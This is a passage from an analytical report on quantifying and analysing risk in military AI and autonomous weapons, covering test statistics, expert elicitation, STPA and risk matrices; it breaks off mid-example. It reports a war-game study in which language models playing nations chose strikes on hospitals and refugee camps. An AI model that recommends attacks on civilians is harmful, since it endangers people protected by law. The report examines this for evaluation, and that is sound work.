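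The tree also helps the army choose between controls. Halving the recogniser's error rate would halve the risk, while halving the chance of jamming would reduce it by only about a third, because the operator can still be late. If the two improvements cost the same, the army should buy the better recogniser.

The answer depends on how the steps are related. Suppose one mission in five takes place during heavy fighting, when the probability of an ambulance appearing is 0.17 and the probability of jamming is 0.6. On other missions, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.05 and 0.2, so an assessor using only the averages would draw the same tree. But ambulances are now more likely to appear when the link is down, which raises the risk to about 1 in 2,200.

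The recogniser's 0.02 is the hardest figure to justify. An engineer can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that this does not work well for a neural network, so the network goes into the tree as a single box, and its failure rate has to come from tests or expert judgement.

### Counting failures in tests

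Suppose testers show the recogniser *n* ambulances and it labels every one correctly. If its true error rate were *p*, and the trials were independent, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the error rate were higher than this, the chance of a run with no errors would be less than one in twenty.

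| Error rate that the tests support | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 300 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| At most 1 in a million | 3 million |
| At most 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

One error in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers would need more than 470 trials in total, with no further error, to bring it back to 1%.

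Software can also pass such a test by being overcautious. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, studied software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. In one simulation, they set the cut-off just high enough to catch all 600 under-age customers, and the software then wrongly stopped 29% of the adults. A recogniser could likewise spare every ambulance in a test by misclassifying many real trucks as ambulances. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the test results, as they did, can make the software look more reliable than it is. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb, partly because some real faces are harder to judge than others, which is also true of ambulances.

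Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such testing would take for an aircraft system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement did not make the testing time practical either.

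Butler and Finelli's result depends on the target failure rate being very low. An army might accept a rate of 1 in 1,000 for a recogniser if the soldiers or weapons it replaces do worse, and running 3,000 trials to check that rate is feasible. Butler and Finelli also accept that testers can measure very low rates for a system that seldom has to act in use but runs quickly in tests. At a tenth of a second per picture, a recogniser could go through three million stored pictures in three and a half days. Finding three million independent pictures is harder, because a thousand frames of the same ambulance on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

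Mathematical proof can reduce the number of trials. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine random tests with software that proves a program correct for whole regions of its inputs. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of the cases that arise in use, testers need to sample only that thousandth, which cuts the trials needed for a one-in-a-billion target from three billion to three million. Ray and Thakkar tried the method on 126 benchmark programs and got an exact failure rate for 59. Their tool works on programs that do simple arithmetic with whole numbers, so it might suit a timer that keeps a warhead safe for the first seconds after launch, but not the neural network that recognises trucks.

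### Scoring and pooling experts

When it is not possible to run enough tests, assessors can ask experts to estimate probabilities. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to collect estimates, because the most senior or most confident person tends to sway the others. The Delphi method instead uses repeated rounds of estimates, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026).

Murray and colleagues used a version of it to estimate how much AI would help criminals attack smaller companies with ransomware. Each of nine security experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. This is slow, since one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues had approached 43 people to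 find the nine.

Organisers can score experts by including questions to which they already know the answers. An expert who gives 90% intervals for 20 such questions should capture the true value in about 18. If only eight do, the expert is overconfident, and the organisers can give that person's other answers less weight. Murray and colleagues did not do this and weighted everyone equally. They did check whether experts gave wider intervals when their estimates were far from the group's. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, but the whole group could still have been wrong.

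The result also depends on the rule used to combine experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of a mislabelled ambulance at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The ordinary average is 3.7%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1%. Assessors should therefore choose the rule before they see the estimates.

Expert estimates can also be a starting point that test results then update. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief with new data, the natural framework for AI risk. Suppose experts estimate an error rate of 1%, and their estimate carries as much weight as 100 trials with one error. After 300 trials without an error, the combined total is one error in 400, and the estimate falls to 0.25%. If the experts were overconfident and their estimate deserved the weight of only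 ten trials, the test results would count for more.

### What war does to the evidence

A recogniser's error rate over farmland is a poor predictor of its error rate in dust. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) accounts for this by defining a model's probability of failure as how often the model would be wrong, given how frequently different inputs occur.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a formula that makes this explicit. It divides the use of a system into cases inside and outside the scope that the tests covered:

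$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{inside})\,P(\text{inside}) + P(\text{failure} \mid \text{outside})\,P(\text{outside})$$

Suppose 300 trials over farmland without an error support an error rate of at most 1%, but an army flies one mission in five over dry country, where the recogniser is wrong 30% of the time. The overall error rate could then be 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 6.8%, and more tests over farmland would barely reduce it. The example given with the formula is a system that recognises stop signs on German streets, where an organisation may be able to keep the second term at zero. An army at war has much less control over where it fights. Browne and Bailey (2025) suggest in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that statistical confidence may take thousands of simulated sorties. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked in the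 Pentagon's AI office, concede in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that testers may need more data than anyone can collect.

Adversaries are a separate problem because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose one pattern in a million makes the recogniser report a truck where there is none. Random tests would probably miss it, and the estimated error rate would be tiny. But an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on decoys all over a town. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists hacking, spoofing and deliberate deception among the reasons such weapons are "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime.

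Updates make old tests less relevant. If developers retrain the recogniser every month and the army can fly 300 test missions a month, the evidence for the current version never supports a rate below 1%. After correcting a line of ordinary code, developers can reasonably argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies. This is harder to show for a retrained network, in which every weight may have changed. Kapusta and colleagues want armed forces to revalidate systems periodically or after particular events, and to make any declaration of assurance conditional on this continued revalidation.

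Finally, failures can share causes. If two recognisers each mislabel 1 ambulance in 100 and fail independently, both will mislabel the same ambulance only once in 10,000. If both were trained on the same pictures, they may mislabel the same ambulances, in which case the second adds almost no protection. Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that even separately written programs fail independently. An operator and a recogniser may also make the same mistake when both rely on a picture obscured by dust.

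All four problems affect verbal ratings as well, because an engineer who writes "remote" relies on the same tests. With numbers, though, analysts can at least calculate how much a missing piece of evidence could matter.

### A collateral damage model with few numbers in it

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) deals with the harm that attacks on an enemy's AI systems, such as malware against decision-support software, could do to civilians who depend on the same networks. Although it looks like a numerical method for this field, it does not estimate the harm that an AI weapon would do.

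The model is an ontology, a structured vocabulary that a computer can reason over. It has classes for the target, the means of attack and the effects. It also has relations, such as the one linking a system to its vulnerabilities. Maathuis and Cools describe two rules with numerical thresholds. If the quality score of the target's data is 0.5 or less and the attack would cause collateral damage, the model marks the decision as carrying collateral risk. If the probability of damage is at least 0.75 and the severity is "Severe", the model indicates that mitigation is needed.

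Maathuis and Cools demonstrate the rules on one invented case. A state plans to use malware on an enemy command system that shares infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. The data quality is 0.45 and the probability of collateral damage is 0.81, so both rules apply, and the attacker might wait until the civilian systems have been disconnected. Maathuis and Cools do not show how they arrived at 0.81. They also do not combine it with any other value in a calculation, so the result would be the same if an analyst had written "very likely".

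The model is therefore closer to a semi-quantitative rating than to a risk estimate. It records which inputs led to which warning, which would help a later investigation. But the threshold is hard to defend, because an attack with a 70% chance of severe harm to civilians would not trigger the second rule.

### Measuring how language models choose targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured the behaviour of large language models directly by having them play six nations in a 14-turn air conflict. In each turn, a nation could take up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 30 times each, with ten runs set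 in each of three regions.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

The intervals are wide, and for the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. The risk also looks smaller when measured per choice than per run. Most LLaMA-3.1 runs included at least one choice of a civilian target, but if all six nations used every action, a run contained 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time.

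Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, which he averaged from three historical attacks on similar targets. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have made the models look more restrained than they were later in a crisis.

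The experiment cannot give a probability that military software will recommend an illegal strike. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. The models also ran whole countries, whereas a planning tool would advise an officer. He had no human players for comparison, so nobody can tell whether officers given the same options would have struck fewer hospitals. All three models are now old. But an army could use the same design to compare two candidate systems before buying one, which would be much more informative than a verbal rating of each.

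### Probabilistic assessment of advanced AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI, with a workbook that leads assessors from a system's capabilities to possible harms in society. They ask for likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history to estimate exact probabilities. These bands resemble the numerical ranges in MIL-STD-882E. They also prefer broad coverage to precision, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question".

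Murray and colleagues produced full distributions of expected harm for nine kinds of cyber attack. They divided each attack into the steps an attacker must complete, multiplied each step's probability of success, and combined the result with the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack. They then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total was. For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated harm.

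One study used human experts for only one scenario because of limited resources, and language models took their place in the rest. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. *Scalable Delphi* focuses on how to evaluate simulated panels like these, and mentions an earlier study in which the models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's. Agreement with people is a weak test of a model's accuracy when nobody has checked how accurate the people are.

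Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Their models are more useful for showing which uncertain figure most affects the result. A military version would be harder to build because states keep much of the relevant data secret.

### When a threshold implies a rate of civilian deaths

Using numbers to determine whether a weapon fires creates a legal difficulty. Suppose an army allows a weapon to attack a person only if its software is 98% confident that the person is a combatant. If the software is well calibrated, about 20 of every 1,000 people it attacks at that score will be civilians, and whoever set the threshold accepted this in advance.

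The army cannot easily defend these deaths as collateral damage. The law tolerates some incidental harm to civilians near a military target, but here the weapon targeted the civilians themselves. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt also counts as a civilian. A threshold does not meet the ICRC's (2026) objection that users cannot know in advance whom the weapon will strike. It gives the commander a rate for 1,000 people but no information about the person in front of the weapon.

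Software that misclassifies 2% of people may be wrong about far more than 2% of those it marks for attack. In a town with 950 civilians and 50 combatants, software that classifies 98% of each group correctly would label 49 combatants and 19 civilians as combatants, so about 28% of the people it marks for attack would be civilians. A confidence score that was accurate in tests with equal numbers of combatants and civilians would be far too high in this town.

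Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that the law does not demand perfection. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle, which forbids attacks that are indiscriminate in nature and attacks that make civilians their object. On a narrow reading, a soldier who reasonably mistakes a farmer for a fighter has not made civilians the object of attack, and the same might be true of an army whose weapon makes such a mistake. This defense depends on whether an army can call a death a mistake when it knew the weapon's error rate beforehand and chose to accept it.

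Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that the law requires one fixed level of certainty, partly because armed forces do not choose targets that way. A commander might reasonably want more certainty about a lone figure near a market than about someone who is shooting. This is a reason not to apply a 98% threshold universally, but an army could still set different numerical thresholds for different situations.

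Verbal thresholds also imply an error rate. If soldiers may attack when they are "reasonably certain", some share of the people they attack will be civilians, whether or not anyone counts them. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. It also reports that 17% of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003 came from friendly fire. That figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate per shot, but it shows that human identification fails often enough to matter.

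Describing the risk vaguely does not save any civilians, but stating an error rate may still do harm. Once an army has approved a rate of 2%, a commander whose weapon achieves 1% may feel free to lower the threshold and attack more people. On the other hand, a court, a parliament or an ally can challenge a stated rate. To judge whether it is too high, they would also need the error rate of soldiers in similar conditions, which armies seldom measure.

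### Where numbers are worth having

Numbers are most useful for a function that performs one narrow task many times, under conditions testers can reproduce and with results they can check. Fuzes, arming timers and radio links often meet these criteria. A ship's defensive gun may too, because engineers can test its sensors against thousands of recorded missile tracks. The ICRC notes that armed forces mostly use today's autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. Tests can resemble real use fairly closely in those settings, but may no longer do so if the enemy builds a different missile.

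An army can estimate a target recogniser's failure rate for a particular region, season and type of target if it has enough independent pictures and tests again after each update. A failure rate for software that drafts plans for a whole campaign would have no clear meaning, because each campaign is different, experts disagree about what a correct plan would be, and nobody can list the situations the software will meet. Comparing two such systems on the same scenarios could still be meaningful.

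Many weapons contain functions of both kinds. For the loitering munition, an army could measure the reliability of the link and the warhead, but the number of ambulances on the road changes from day to day. The army could therefore use a range instead of a single figure for the chance that an ambulance enters the search area. If that chance is between 1% and 30%, and the other figures in the tree hold, the risk per mission is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 660. An army that tolerates a risk of 1 in 500 could accept the whole range, but one that tolerates only 1 in 2,000 would have to find out more about the ambulances before flying the mission.

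## Analysing unsafe control instead of component failure

The fault tree for the loitering munition combines separate failures, such as a jammed link and an operator who reacts too late. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part works as specified. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control instead of reliability. She developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find commands that could lead to harm, whether or not anything breaks.

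### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

Engineers usually divide a system into parts, work out how each could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not affect each other through feedback. A mechanical fuze nearly meets these conditions, but an operator and a planning program do not, because each reacts to the other.

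In one of their examples, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile in a planned test, but the software launched a live one because an antenna was in the dummy's way. The designers had intended the software to choose whichever missile was better placed, so making it more reliable would not have prevented the launch.

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts of a system interact. Two airliners with no faults can still collide, so somebody or something has to keep them apart. In her model, accidents happen when nothing enforces limits of this kind. Controls include interlocks and autopilots, but also training, procedures and laws.

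She also objects to assigning failure probabilities to software and people, arguing that neither fails at random. This is only partly convincing. A recogniser may always give the same answer to the same picture, but dusty ambulances will appear at unpredictable times, so testers can still estimate how often it will be wrong in given conditions. But nobody can estimate a rate for an interaction that nobody has noticed, and STPA is meant to find such interactions.

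In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, Vuletić (2026) applies Leveson's argument to military command. He thinks AI shifts practical control away from officers because it influences which information they see and which options look feasible. His argument is conceptual, and he offers no data for it.

### The four steps

Analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they could not accept, such as the loss of lives, aircraft or the mission, and then list the hazards. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. "The drone attacks a protected vehicle" would be a hazard, and a recogniser mislabelling the vehicle would be a cause to look for later. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.

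The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top, commands going down and feedback coming up. It shows who can command whom, but the recipient of a command may not obey it. Every controller, whether a person or a program, has a "process model", its current picture of what it controls.

Analysts then take each command in turn and look for situations that would make it unsafe. There are four ways this can happen:

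1. The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
2. The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. A continuous command lasts too long or stops too soon.

The context is essential because an order to attack is unsafe only in some circumstances. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but this claim applies only to the types. An analyst who does not consider that a hospital might move during a battle will not list the commands that the move would make unsafe.

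Finally, analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could go wrong after it is issued. The cause may lie in the controller, the feedback it receives, the path the command takes, or the process under control. Thomas (2025) has since made this step more systematic in *Developing STPA Scenarios*. Analysts first write high-level scenarios in four classes, and only later refine them and look for detailed solutions.

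### A drone launched from a helicopter

Suppose a helicopter carries a small attack drone. This example and its figures are invented.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Gives the operator the mission and the no-strike areas | The operator's radio reports |
| Operator in the helicopter | Approves targets for the planner, and can call off an attack | A map, the planned route and the drone's pictures |
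| AI planner | Sends the drone its route, height and attack orders | The positions of the drone and the target |

The losses are the death of civilians or friendly troops, the loss of the helicopter, and a failed mission. Two of the hazards are that the drone attacks a protected person or object, and that it flies too close to the helicopter. Analysts could write down these three unsafe control actions, among others:

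| Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The planner orders an attack while the target is inside a current no-strike area | The planner must not order an attack on a target inside a current no-strike area |
| The operator calls off an attack less than six seconds before impact, with an ambulance beside the target | The operator must be able to call off an attack at least six seconds before impact |
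| The planner keeps the drone climbing when it is within 100 metres of the helicopter's height | The planner must stop the climb at least 100 metres below the helicopter |

The planner could break the no-strike constraint even with every part in working order. At 10:00 the operator approves an army truck as a target. At 10:05 the commander declares a no-strike area around a field hospital that has just moved, and the operator enters it on the map. But the planner loads no-strike areas only at launch, as specified. The operator can see the area on the map and assumes the planner has it too. At 10:08 the truck drives into the area and the planner orders the attack.

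The design should therefore send each new area to the planner at once, and the planner should confirm receipt. If the planner cannot confirm that its list is current, it must not order an attack. The operator's map should also show which areas the planner is using. Drawing the control structure alone could have revealed this problem, since no command carries new areas from the operator to the planner and no feedback shows the operator which list the planner has.

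The call-off can also come too late when every part works. The planner chooses a low approach behind a ridge to hide the drone from enemy radar, so the road beside the target comes into view only eight seconds before impact. The picture takes one second to reach the operator, who needs three more to notice an ambulance and react, which leaves four seconds. The order takes one second to arrive and the drone needs five to turn away, so the operator is two seconds too late. A faster operator might save one second. It would be better to forbid the planner any approach that keeps the road in view for less than ten seconds before impact. An ambulance that turns onto the road less than ten seconds before impact would need a different safeguard.

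The climb towards the helicopter, by contrast, could result from an ordinary failure. If the drone's height sensor sticks at 200 metres, the planner will keep commanding the drone to climb. The drone needs a second, independent height sensor, and the planner must stop the climb when their readings differ.

An engineer could add "the planner uses an old list" to a fault tree, so older methods can represent such problems. STPA's advantage is that its questions lead analysts to look for them. The software control categories in MIL-STD-882E would show that the planner has a lot of authority and needs thorough analysis, but not which of its orders could be dangerous.

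### The US Army's experience

The safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command used STPA to analyse its future helicopter concepts and "launched effects", small uncrewed aircraft that a larger one releases in flight. The Army cancelled one of the helicopters, an armed scout, in February 2024. According to Mutuel, the analysis found missing interfaces between parts of the system and produced test cases that cover several disciplines.

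The office wanted a method for analysing the equipment and its use together. A conventional analysis may treat a helicopter's software, its crew's training and Army doctrine separately, even though a mismatch among them can create a hazard. With STPA, specialists in safety, cybersecurity, software and human factors can work on the same control structure at the same time.

The office's example list of stakeholders includes commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff, ground scouts, pilot instructors and noncombatants. Noncombatants therefore count in deciding which losses matter. But the groups Mutuel says need representation come from operations, sustainment, engineering and training, so someone else would have to represent noncombatants.

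Mutuel does not say how many interfaces were missing or compare the results with an older method's, so the case shows that STPA can be used on such a system but not how much it adds. The office concludes that existing hazard analyses may be poorly suited to the flexible ways armies will use AI, and that system-theoretic analysis offers "an avenue but not a complete solution".

### Comparisons with failure mode and effects analysis

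The most common alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and trace the effect on the whole. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Two studies by other researchers support a weaker claim.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) evaluates STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students trained in all three. The students were split into three groups of seven, and every group used each technique on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes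 and an aircraft collision warning system.

| Measure | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards found (Sulaman and colleagues) | 22 | 21 | Not tested |
| Hazards that only this method found | 9 | 8 | Not tested |
| Share of the safety requirements listed (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner) | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Average time per task | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

In the car study, the methods shared 13 hazards, but each missed several that the other found, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does. (The published matching of hazards actually leaves 11 that only STPA found, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries.) FMEA also did well on software, supposedly its weak point. STPA was better at finding detailed causes, such as delayed signals. Of the hazards that only one method found, STPA found all those that came from interactions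 between components.

Sulaman and colleagues found no hazards from human error with either method, perhaps because the driver has little to do with this system. That makes the study a poor guide to a drone with a commander and an operator. They also used one analyst per method, so the differences in results may partly reflect the analysts. They judged that the two methods took about the same time but did not measure it precisely.

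The student experiment favours STPA more clearly. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements, and both differences were statistically significant. Its output per minute was about 10% higher. However, the percentages in the table add up to 100, so each is a technique's share of everything the students listed, not the share of real dangers it identified. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner caution that the sample was small and that students may not represent professionals.

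Neither study supports the claim of much lower cost. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. The effort may still be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes the method for the most advanced AI models, cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But that judgement was made in hindsight, and the trial concerned the reliability of an online service, not physical safety.

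### Learned controllers and drone swarms

STPA can produce the constraint that a recogniser must not label an ambulance as a truck. However, stating the constraint does not ensure that a neural network satisfies it, because the network has no labelling rule that an engineer could rewrite.

One response is to extend the analysis to how developers build the network. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes a version called DeepSTPA, which also treats development choices as control actions. For the drone, an unsafe action might be releasing a recogniser trained without pictures of dusty ambulances. In the paper's own comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and may behave in ways that nobody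 designed.

Another response is to have something simpler than the network enforce the constraint. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a neural network that flies an aircraft while a separate safety function can intervene to prevent a collision or keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Engineers can check the safety function more easily than the network. This works well for limits on distance and height, but a safety function that had to recognise ambulances would probably need its own neural network.

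STPA is also spreading to software that advises people. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses it to complement traditional hazard analysis in designing an AI aid for operators who deal with hydrogen leaks.

The closest published military case comes from Norway's defence research institute. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) studied a five-day course for operators of the Valkyrie drone swarm (unrelated to the US jet of that name). Trainees switched between the roles of mission operator, who assigns tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. They controlled up to three reconnaissance drones at once. The researchers used an extension of STPA that examines nine elements of coordination, such as authority, communication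 and predictability.

Some operators could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially when switching roles, and this delayed tasks. During flights with several drones, alerts such as "new detection" sometimes came so fast that operators missed other cues. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue its task. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the link dropped or a battery ran low. A list of component failures would have included the lost link and the low battery, but probably not the confusion about who was in charge.

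Stensrud and colleagues proposed that the screen should show each task's status and who has authority to give commands, and that training should include more scenarios with active adversaries. They did not test whether these changes reduce mistakes. The drones were unarmed, and the detailed analysis drew on a training session in February 2024, so the rate of such confusion in combat is unknown.

### Teams, boundaries and adversaries

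The results depend heavily on who does the analysis, and a poor analysis can still produce a neat diagram and a long list of constraints. Mutuel calls the project team "foundational to success" and wants it to include several disciplines, different depths of expertise, an experienced facilitator, and people willing to question their own assumptions. If nobody on the team knows that field hospitals move, the team may never write the no-strike scenario.

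Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst creates, and advise including whatever the designers have some control over. If a drone company drew the boundary around the planner and the drone, the commander's new no-strike area would be outside the boundary, and the company might never ask how the planner learns of the new area. A wider boundary would include the commander, other aircraft and the staff who maintain the list, but the company has little control over them. In a briefing, Mutuel asks of one such network, "Where is the 'system under analysis'?"

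Adversaries are hard to fit into the method because it was designed around people who want the system to be safe. The Army office does not list bad actors as stakeholders. Leveson and Thomas consider them in the last step, by asking whether somebody could block, fake or alter a command or its feedback. Asking this about the drone would show that an enemy could send a false no-strike area to protect a weapons depot.

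This extra question is less useful when an enemy exploits a constraint without tampering with anything. Suppose the drone always abandons an attack when an ambulance is near. An enemy who learns this could park ambulances beside its own trucks, which would defeat the mission and endanger medical crews. Analysts could add this scenario, but they would have to think of it themselves, and once they had addressed it, the enemy would think of others.

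### Why priorities still need a rating

STPA does not produce a risk level. It is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. This prevents a team from dismissing a hazard with an optimistic guess about its likelihood, but it also produces long lists in which a remote possibility looks the same as something that happens every week.

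Early in a design, this may matter little, because engineers can meet many constraints cheaply before they have built anything. But an army with a finished drone and money for only one repair has to choose what to fix. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to, but all three unsafe actions in the helicopter example could kill people, so severity alone is not enough to rank them.

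Other authors have therefore added rankings. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) does so for electric aircraft that take off vertically, and cites earlier work that borrowed FMEA's "risk priority number". Analysts calculate this number by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, which brings back the problem of multiplying ranks. The car study scored each of the three from 1 to 5. An attacker who impersonates a sensor got 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, while a fault in switching to manual braking got 80. Sulaman and colleagues warn that the number can mislead in cases like the attacker's.

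*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on the Pentagon's risk matrix, uses STPA to improve the matrix. The combination makes sense because loss scenarios give assessors narrower questions to answer. Assessors may not know how often a drone will attack a hospital, but they can look up how often commanders changed no-strike areas during past flights and how long the changes took to reach the operators.

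## Whether qualitative ratings rank risks correctly and consistently

An army that can afford to fix only some hazards needs ratings that put the worst ones first. It also needs two assessors to give the same drone the same rating. Critics say risk matrices often rank hazards wrongly and produce inconsistent ratings. Anyone can check the ranking with arithmetic, but finding out whether assessors agree takes experiments.

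### Cox's conditions for a sound matrix

The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, measured the size of a risk as probability times severity and asked when a grid's levels agree with that measure. He set three conditions:

- *Weak consistency*: every hazard at the top level is a larger risk than every hazard at the bottom level.
- *Betweenness*: a small rise in both severity and probability cannot take a hazard straight from the bottom level to the top.
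- *Consistent colouring*: hazards of equal size get the same level, as far as a grid allows, at least at the top and bottom. The name comes from the red, yellow and green of most matrices.

A risk matrix is weakly consistent if every risk in its top level is larger than every risk in its bottom level. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why a top-level cell in such a matrix can never share an edge with a bottom-level cell. Suppose severity and probability both run from 0 to 1, and a High cell sits directly above a Low cell, with the border at a probability of 0.5. Both cells cover severities from 0.5 to 1. A hazard with severity 0.5 and probability 0.51 has a size (severity times probability) of about 0.26 and ranks as High, while one with severity 1 and probability 0.49 has a size of 0.49 and ranks as Low. A weakly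 consistent matrix therefore needs at least three levels, so that another level can separate the top from the bottom.

The lowest row and the lowest column cannot contain a top-level cell either, because they include hazards whose probability or severity is close to zero. From all three conditions together, Cox proves that every cell in the lowest row and column must have the bottom level, and that the next row and column cannot contain the top one. A three-by-three matrix with three levels then has only one valid layout:

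| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium probability | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low probability | Low | Low | Low |

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports that a four-by-four matrix with three risk levels has only one valid layout, and a five-by-five matrix has two. Few designers seem to know this. The petroleum magazine JPT reports that a review of published oil-industry matrices found inconsistent colours in most of them, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

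Even a valid matrix can rank few pairs of hazards with certainty. Only a High and a Low hazard are sure to be ranked correctly against each other, because the range of Medium risks overlaps with both. If hazards are spread evenly across the three-by-three grid, about 12% of random pairs consist of one High and one Low. Cox estimates that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of random pairs.

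### When severe hazards are rare

Risk matrices perform worst when severe hazards are usually rare and mild ones common. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this pattern wherever risk management has already made the most severe hazards less frequent. Many weapons programmes probably fit it, because engineers work hardest on the hazards that could kill someone.

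Cox's example is a two-by-two matrix with both scales cut at 0.5. A hazard that is low on both scales ranks as Low, one that is high on both ranks as High, and the rest are Medium. Suppose that each hazard's probability equals 0.75 minus its severity:

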